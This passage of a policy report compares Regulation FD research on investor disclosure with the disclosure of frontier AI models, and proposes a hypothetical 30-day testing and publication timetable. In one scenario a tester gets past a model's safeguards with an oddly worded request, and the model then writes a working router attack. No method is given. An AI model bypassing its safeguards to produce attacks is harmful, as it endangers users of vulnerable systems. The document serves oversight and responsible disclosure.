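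Solomon and Soltes (2015), in *What Are We Meeting For?*, obtained one medium-sized company's records of more than 900 private meetings with 340 institutions over six years. They compared the meetings with the institutions' quarterly shareholdings. When investors who had met the managers bought more shares, the price tended to rise the following month, by 4.2% for a typical variation in their buying. Buying by investors who had met the managers in some other quarter didn't predict price rises, so the result isn't explained just by better investors getting more meetings.

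Hedge funds traded better after a meeting, but pension funds and investment advisers did not. This suggests that managers were not revealing next quarter's earnings, since almost anyone in the room could have profited from that. The managers also said they were careful and had the company's top lawyer present. Hedge funds may ask better questions or know more beforehand. They may also request a meeting when they already have good information from elsewhere, in which case the meeting would explain less of their success. The evidence comes from a single company, which may be unusual because it was willing to share its records.

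A much larger study, *What Do Investors Learn in Private Meetings?* (Becht, Franks and Wagner, 2026), used notes of about 4,700 meetings that Standard Life Investments, a large British fund manager, held with companies between 2007 and 2015. A language model classified the contents, and about two thirds of the information was "soft", meaning impressions and judgements rather than facts and figures.

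In December 2015, the fund manager met the chairman of the construction company Carillion and noted that he was a "light touch" who admitted the company had made little progress on its strategy. Two weeks later, the fund manager's analyst changed the advice on the shares from "hold" to "sell". Carillion collapsed in January 2018. The chairman had not given away a secret figure, but someone who only read the company's announcements would not have seen how he behaved.

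Funds gained 0.15% to 0.19% on each position they traded within a few days of a meeting with senior managers, or $15,000 to $19,000 on a $10 million holding. Only 17 of the meetings (0.4%) involved unpublished information that could be expected to move the share price, and the researchers found no evidence of trading around those meetings.

This is reassuring about Standard Life's compliance, but 17 meetings is a small sample, and an employee who planned to trade on a secret would be unlikely to write it in the notes. British companies must also publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, a stricter duty than Regulation FD's. American companies can legally withhold more, so their managers have more information they could accidentally reveal.

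### Why small companies may have paid more

Gomes and colleagues studied companies on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, comparing the two years before the SEC proposed Regulation FD with the two years after it took effect. They classed the smaller half of companies as small and the largest fifth as big. The small companies had an average market value of $71 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*.

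| Company size | Change in analysts' coverage | Share of quarters with early earnings news | Estimated cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Down 17% | No clear change | Up |
| Medium | Down 5% | From 9.6% to 14.6% | Up |
| Big | Up 7% | From 10.1% to 18.1% | No clear change |

After Regulation FD, big companies replaced private hints with public announcements and gained analysts. Small companies did neither, and the share of them with a published forecast from at least one analyst in a typical quarter fell from about 65% to about 50%.

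The likely reason is that a small company costs almost as much to study as a large one, but brokers earn less from trading the small company's shares. Suppose covering a small company costs $100,000 a year and brings in $120,000 of business from clients when the analyst has private access. If that business falls to $80,000 once the analyst hears everything at the same time as everyone else, the analyst will drop the company. A big company might bring in $2 million of business either way.

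The cost of capital is the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares. The researchers estimated it by measuring how strongly a group of shares moves with the difference in returns between small and big companies. Investors usually expect higher returns from shares that carry more of this risk. For small companies, the measure rose by 0.71 after Regulation FD. Small companies' shares had returned an average of 0.16% a month more than big companies' shares, so the increase adds about 0.11 percentage points a month to the cost of capital, or almost 1.4 a year. A small company that raised $10 million by selling shares would have to offer investors nearly $140,000 more a year in expected returns.

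Small companies that had no analysts before the rule, and so had no coverage to lose, showed no significant increase in their cost of capital. This is probably the best evidence that Regulation FD was responsible, rather than the recession, which could also have made small companies seem riskier. The fall in coverage also remained when the researchers treated the recession quarters separately.

The 1.4% estimate is still shaky because it depends on how small companies performed in an unusual six-year period. When the researchers repeated the test on 15 standard groups of small and medium-sized shares, they found a significant increase in only eight.

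Foreign companies listed in the US were exempt from Regulation FD, yet their analyst coverage and early announcements changed in much the same way as those of American companies of similar size. Gomes and colleagues suggest that foreign companies copied American practice, and point out that some had similar rules at home. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if something other than Regulation FD had drawn analysts towards big companies.

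Other research supports the general finding, though not the exact cost. *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, 2006) found that analysts' forecasts for the same company varied more after the rule, particularly for small companies and technology companies. *Regulation FD: A Review and Synthesis of the Academic Literature* (Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson, 2013) concluded that the rule made access to information more equal without harming the average company, but reduced the total information available about small or high-technology companies.

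Gomes and colleagues found that small companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and software, lost 21% of their analyst coverage, compared with 11% for other small companies. The reason may be that technology companies' information is harder to convey in a press release than in a private conversation, where an analyst who doesn't understand a new product can ask follow-up questions.

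### The credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The SEC originally exempted disclosures to these agencies from Regulation FD if they used the information only to produce a rating and made their ratings public. A company could therefore tell an agency about a plan to borrow heavily without telling stock analysts.

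Jorion, Liu and Shi examined the result in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD* (2005). If credit rating agencies kept their private access while share analysts lost theirs, investors should learn more from rating changes than before. Share prices did react much more strongly to both downgrades and upgrades after the rule. Another possible explanation is that investors worried more about debt during the downturn and after the Enron scandal, but that explains the response to downgrades better than the response to upgrades.

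The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required the SEC to remove Regulation FD's exemption for credit rating agencies. The SEC did so on 29 September that year, without asking for public comment because it had no discretion under the law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Removes Credit Rating Agency Exemption From Regulation FD* (2010).

The removal may have changed very little in practice. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2010) advised that companies could deal with registered rating agencies as before, because the agencies were never among the groups the rule covers. The 2010 change therefore doesn't show what happens when a specialist reviewer loses private access.

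Credit rating agencies are the closest parallel in this research to a safety institute, because they receive confidential information and publish a conclusion. Jorion, Liu and Shi's result suggests that outsiders can learn from the conclusion without seeing the information behind it. But access doesn't guarantee good judgement. Before the financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed, and the banks selling those investments paid for the ratings. A safety institute doesn't usually depend on developers for money, though it may depend on them for access.

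### Which findings could apply to AI

The evidence on enforcement probably applies best to AI, because it concerns how companies respond to the risk of punishment. If one lost court case was enough for companies to start giving investors private hints again, AI developers may also become less careful about publishing required safety reports when nobody enforces the requirement. The studies of *Siebel* suggest watching what officials do after the first serious violation and whether courts support them.

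The estimates of trading costs and the cost of capital have little to do with AI safety. They may matter to small listed AI companies, which have complicated products and few analysts, but are unlikely to matter much to Anthropic or Alphabet. Among big companies, Gomes and colleagues found no significant difference in lost analyst coverage between those with many intangible assets and those with few. Analysts are also unlikely to stop following a company worth over a trillion dollars because they can't get private hints.

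Regulation FD seems to have changed what companies talk about. They published more about the current quarter, where they could give a definite number. A duty to publish might similarly lead AI developers to publish more scores on standard tests and say little about what their next models might be able to do. Counting the pages in system cards would not reveal this change, just as counting companies' announcements would not reveal that analysts had difficulty forecasting future years.

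The Regulation FD studies don't show whether wider publication would make developers tell safety institutes less. Analysts received less private information because the rule restricted it, whereas a duty to publish a safety report doesn't stop a developer from telling an institute more in private. A developer might still hold back for fear that the information will come out. Charnock and colleagues argue that confidentiality encourages openness, but they predict this behaviour rather than measure it.

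To measure whether a new publication rule makes developers less open, institutes could record what they ask each developer for, what they receive and how long it takes, both before and after the rule takes effect. Developers that the rule doesn't cover could serve as the comparison group. With so few frontier developers, the result would be closer to a set of case studies than to the research on thousands of listed companies. It would still be better evidence than developers' own predictions, since they have an obvious interest in saying they would be less open.

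## How to write a disclosure timetable for a frontier model

A developer that tells some people about a model early also has to decide how long their head start lasts, what ends it, and what happens if the plan goes wrong. These points are easier to agree on before anyone has a reason to argue about them.

### Four designs

| Design | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone told at once | Equal access, with no head start to leak or trade on | Attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, and outside testers find problems only after launch |
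| Government first, with a fixed publication date | Testing before launch, and the public's chance to check it afterwards | Testers rush to meet the date, or officials keep moving it |
| Government first, with no duty to publish | Test methods and trade secrets | Outsiders can't tell a careful review from a careless or political one |
| Partners first | People who use the partners' software | The developer chooses who gets protection, and nothing obvious ends the head start |

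Telling everyone at once is the fairest design and the simplest to run. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why it can still leave people less safe. In the model, attackers and defenders race over the same software flaw. The attacker has to find it and write an attack, while the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each week, each side has some chance of finishing its current stage, and better AI raises that chance.

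For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chances are 31% for finding the flaw, 26% for writing an attack, 31% for writing a fix and 37% for testing it. A stage with a 31% chance takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, or about 3.2. Shipping takes one week. For a single flaw, the averages are:

- attacker with Mythos: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks
- attacker with the older Claude Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks
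- defender with Mythos: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

If the attacker and the defender both have Mythos, the attack is ready about three weeks before the fix. If only the defender has it, the fix ships about a week and a half before the attack is ready. Withholding the model from both doesn't give the defender this advantage.

With two flaws to fix, the best head start in the model is 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release would. The finding that a head start reduces attacks is more convincing than the exact numbers, because the weekly chances are estimates by five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. They based their estimates on test results, system cards and data on how soon attacks follow a released fix. The best length also depends on the assumed downside of delay. The model assumes that attackers never get early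 access, but outsiders were using Mythos Preview on its launch day.

Recent proposals for government review differ mainly in what the public learns. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for agency access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore count back from the partners' access, not from the public launch, and the order sets no date for informing the public. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

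Google DeepMind co-founder Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, also suggests up to 30 days, with review by a mostly industry-funded standards body. He would encourage developers to publish model cards, but he gives no date for publishing the review. Under a plan from the advocacy group ARI, developers would report confidentially on how far they have automated their own research, and the public would get an annual aggregate report. That is better than publishing nothing, but nobody could use it to judge how officials handled a particular model.

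Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) comes closest to setting a fixed publication date. A developer would publish a system card when it puts a significantly more capable or less protected model on general release, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. The weakness is that the system card requirement depends on general release, so giving Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners in April would not have triggered it. Anthropic published a 244-page card anyway, according to the security writer cyberwarrior76 in *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview*.

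Partners-first programmes can have publication dates too. Anthropic promised a public progress report on Glasswing within 90 days, as Info-Tech Research Group noted, and published an update after 45 days. But it set no date for the end of the partners' head start.

### A hypothetical 30-day timetable

The following hypothetical timetable is for a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. It combines a fixed publication date with early access for defenders.

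| Choice | Day 1: testers | Day 10: selected defenders | Day 30: the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The model with and without safeguards, and the developer's own test results | Use of the model on their own software | The model with safeguards, and the system card |
| Recipients | A safety institute and two independent testing groups | 40 organisations that maintain widely used software and meet published criteria | Everyone |
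| Secrecy terms | No trading; free to publish conclusions from day 30 | No trading and no use in product development; free to warn anyone who can fix a flaw | None |
| Extensions | Testers can ask for up to 14 more days | None, unless the launch moves | One, of up to 14 days, with a public reason |
| Redactions | Nothing that affects the tests | Other organisations' unfixed flaws | Attack methods and test questions, with a note of each omission |

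Testers go first because the developer can still act on what they find. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that before training a model, companies say which outside groups will test it and how many weeks they will have. Outsiders could then check whether the testers got that time. In this example, the testers have nine days before any defender gets the model and another 20 before the launch.

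The contract needs to include the testers' right to publish. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators must keep confidential details private but may otherwise publish their concerns, including any about how the developer treated them. Without such a term, a developer could use a secrecy agreement to suppress a bad review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, covers publication, disputes and conflicts of interest in its protocols for four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research.

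*Asymmetry by Design* describes three levels of early access for developers of defensive software. A company can open previews to all security developers, only those who can build products that meet specific defensive needs, or only those who serve the highest-priority sectors. The middle option suits this example. With forty recipients, the risk of a leak is already high. If each has an illustrative 1% risk of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 33%.

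Twenty days would let defenders fix some of their worst flaws, but most users would not have installed the fixes by the launch. By late May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found were taking two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so the average presumably excludes many of the slow ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A developer whose model is a big advance in hacking should probably allow more than 20 days, unless it expects a competitor to release something similar within weeks.

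### Publishing the fact without the details

If a timetable copied Regulation FD's requirement to tell the public simultaneously, early testing would be pointless because everyone would get the test results at once. The timetable can instead have the developer announce the early access almost immediately and publish the test results on day 30.

Google's Project Zero publishes a disclosure timetable for software flaws. Its public log, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS on 30 October 2026 and that the 90-day deadline is 28 January 2027. Willis (2025), announcing the policy for Project Zero, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers".

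An AI developer could publish a similar entry by day 7:

> Outside testing of a new language model began on 1 March. One government institute and two private groups have access. About 40 software maintainers will join on 10 March. We will publish a report on 30 March, whether or not we release the model.

The last sentence commits the developer to a public date for the report, even if the launch is postponed. It also reduces the value of inside information, since nobody can profit from secretly knowing when the report will appear. Belfield points out that companies may regard release dates as commercially sensitive, because competitors could change their own plans in response. Promising a report on 30 March reveals a little less than promising a launch.

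A developer can also be frank about a danger without explaining how to cause it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The public learned what kind of danger the model posed, but the description gave attackers no method. Anthropic similarly reported that its Glasswing partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it withheld most of the details until users had the fixes.

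The register in this example names the early recipients on day 30 but does not name any product with an unfixed flaw, because attackers could use an AI model to search a named product quickly. Google Project Zero (2019) argues that announcing that, say, Android's media server has a flaw doesn't help attackers much, because all complex software has flaws. That was a good argument when searching took experts months, but it is weaker now. Project Zero has more reason to name products in its own reports, because doing so alerts companies that have to pass the fix on to their users.

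### Three things that could go wrong

| Event | Who decides | What the public hears | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak on day 18 | A disclosure officer at the developer | That the model exists, what kinds of organisation have it, and what kind of information leaked | Day 19 |
| Serious risk found on day 24 | The developer's head of safety can delay the launch; only the board can go ahead against the testers' advice | Whether the launch will move, the kind of risk, and the date of the next update | Day 27 |
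| Release cancelled on day 28 | The chief executive | That the release is off, broadly why, and whether staff still use the model | Day 30, with a fuller report by day 60 |

The three events are alternatives, each starting from the original plan.

### The leak on day 18

If an engineer at one of the 40 defenders shows a friend the model's name, test scores and planned launch date, and the friend posts them online, the developer has 24 hours to confirm the basic facts, starting when a senior official learns of the leak. The leak is closest to what Regulation FD calls a non-intentional disclosure, because the developer did not choose to tell the friend.

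Two parts of the eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions* are worth leaving out of an AI timetable. One is the extra time allowed until the stock exchange next opens, which the timetable doesn't need. The other is the exemption for leaks that breach a duty to the company. This exemption may be fair to the company, but a leak gives some people an advantage regardless of who was at fault.

If the chief executive deliberately tells a favoured investor the launch date, the timetable should require the developer to publish it at the same time. A listed developer may have to do so by law.

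A 24-hour deadline suits a leak of this kind because the developer already has the information and can confirm it without any engineering work. Publishing the information lets everyone else catch up at once and harms nobody except perhaps the developer. No extension is needed, even if the developer doesn't yet know how the leak happened, since it can say so and investigate.

After drafts about Mythos leaked in March, Anthropic confirmed the model to *Fortune* and blamed the leak on human error, as cyberwarrior76 recounts. It published the system card later, with the official announcement. This order is roughly right, because a leak shouldn't force a developer to launch before testers have finished.

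Some leaks need a more careful response. If the friend had posted a list of unfixed flaws, the developer would need to warn the affected maintainers within hours and tell the public that sensitive material had leaked, without repeating it or confirming which entries were real. If outsiders had gained access to the model, the developer would need to cut them off and announce the breach by day 19. In the Mythos case, the press reported the unauthorised access only after two weeks.

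### The serious risk on day 24

A tester finds that an oddly worded request gets past the model's safeguards, and the model then writes a working attack on a popular office router. The developer can block the request on its own servers, but only the manufacturer can fix the router.

Applying Regulation FD's 24-hour deadline to an unfixed flaw would be a mistake. Publishing earnings news quickly reduces harm because insiders lose their advantage once everyone has the news. But an unfixed flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn about it, because most of them can't repair it and some will exploit it.

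The tester may also be wrong. People assessed 1,752 apparently serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had found. About 9% weren't real, and only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. A human tester with a working attack is more reliable, but the developer still needs time to reproduce the result. This timetable allows three days for that, which leaves three days before the planned launch.

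The developer can keep the 24-hour deadline for private warnings. By day 25, it tells the manufacturer how the attack works and tells the safety institute about both problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's list of what it might tell a government about a serious unmitigated risk: the relevant features of the model, the test results, and the plans for reducing the risk. These are sensible contents for the warning to the institute, but a timetable should replace "may include" with "will include".

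#### Who can stop the launch

The example lets one senior person delay the launch but requires the whole board to overrule the testers, because a mistaken launch could hurt people who had no say in it. If the board overrules them, it must publish its reasons by day 30. The board still has a financial interest in launching, and the leaders of the big developers disagree about what the government's role should be.

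According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the start. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, whose reviews would be voluntary at first. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

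Anthropic's framework is more tentative than that summary of Amodei's position. It offers several options, including one in which the agency would have to ask a court to stop a release. In an emergency, a temporary order could take effect immediately and lapse after a set period if the court didn't uphold it. The court option would work well with a timetable, because an official who wanted to hold a model back for months would have to persuade a court.

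#### Extensions

In the example, the developer can move the launch once, from day 30 to day 44, if it has a specific fix to finish. This is based on Project Zero's two-week extension, which also requires a commitment to release a fix in that time. Project Zero marks late cases in its public records and lists its larger exceptions and their lengths. It made 10 of these larger exceptions in 2,103 cases, so a deadline can allow exceptions and still be effective.

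A software company often wants more time, and Project Zero loses little by refusing. An AI developer, by contrast, loses revenue every day its launch is delayed, so it is more likely to ask for too little time. Officials don't bear that lost revenue and may ask for too much. Anyone who wants a second extension should therefore have to convince an outside reviewer, and the register should show who asked, for how long and for what general reason. The report due on day 30 is still published on time, with a note if testing is incomplete.

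The router flaw has its own deadline, because the manufacturer doesn't control the launch and the developer doesn't control the fix. Under Project Zero's rules, with the report arriving on day 24, the technical details would come out as follows:

- If the manufacturer releases a fix on day 38, the details come out on day 68.
- If there is no fix and no extension, they come out on day 114.
- If the fix arrives during a 14-day extension, they come out by day 144 at the latest.
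- If attackers are already using the flaw and no fix arrives within a week, they come out on day 31.

The developer could therefore launch on day 44 while many routers are still vulnerable. It would rely on the repaired safeguards to stop the attack, even though the tester has just shown that the safeguards can fail. A more cautious developer would launch without the model's most advanced hacking abilities and add them later for security professionals.

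#### Redactions

The system card has to describe the failure without explaining how to reproduce it. Anthropic's framework allows developers to remove trade secrets, information that would endanger the public and anything the law protects, but they must note the nature of each omission. An independent evaluator would see the full version and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. A good test, which Anthropic proposes for its regular risk reports, is whether outsiders could reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the information.

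If the developer writes only "some safety findings redacted" in the system card, readers can't tell whether the problem was trivial or alarming. The developer could instead write that a tester got past the safeguards in 6 of 20 attempts and produced a working attack on a common network device, and that the same method failed in 50 attempts after a repair. It could add that it has removed two paragraphs describing the method. This gives attackers very little help and lets other readers judge the result.

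Some information can go to the government in full and to the public in outline. Belfield gives the example of data centre security. A company could say publicly that its security meets its commitments and give the government the details. The public would have to take the company's word for it, unless an evaluator who had seen the details confirmed the claim.

### The cancelled release

On day 28 the chief executive decides not to release the model at all. If every duty to publish depends on a launch, the public may never hear about the model, even though dozens of organisations have used it and the developer's own staff may keep using it.

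Anthropic's six-monthly reports would cover part of this gap, because they include internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. But a developer might stop using a model before the next report comes out. In the example, the promised notice still appears on day 30. A fuller report follows by day 60, covering the four subjects Charnock and colleagues recommend for models in internal use: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. If the developer has deleted the model, the part on usage can be one sentence.

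Secrecy agreements should end on a calendar date. If they last "until launch", cancelling the launch makes them permanent, and a tester who found the reason for the cancellation could never talk about it. The testers can publish their conclusions from day 30, with the same redactions as before. The trading ban should continue until the developer has published the important facts. The defenders lose access to the model on day 28, but they keep their findings, and the deadlines for fixing the flaws they found still apply.

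A reasonable objection to this rule is that a developer with a doubtful model might test it only internally to avoid having to announce a failure. Competitors would also learn that an approach had not worked. To limit what they learn, the stated reason for cancelling can be a single word, such as "safety", "cost" or "performance". To avoid discouraging outside tests, the regular risk reports should cover powerful internal models whether or not outsiders have tested them.

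### A checklist for real sequences

1. What can each early recipient do before the launch that would be less useful afterwards?
2. Did the public know about the early access while it was happening?
3. Is there a calendar date for publication that still applies if the launch moves or never happens?
4. Who can extend the date, for how long, and does the public see each extension?
5. After a leak, did the developer confirm the basic facts within a day without repeating anything dangerous?
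6. Did the people who could fix a danger hear about it before the people who couldn't?
7. Can a reader judge the level of risk despite the redactions, and has someone independent seen the full version?
8. Are the testers free to say publicly that they disagree with the developer or the government?
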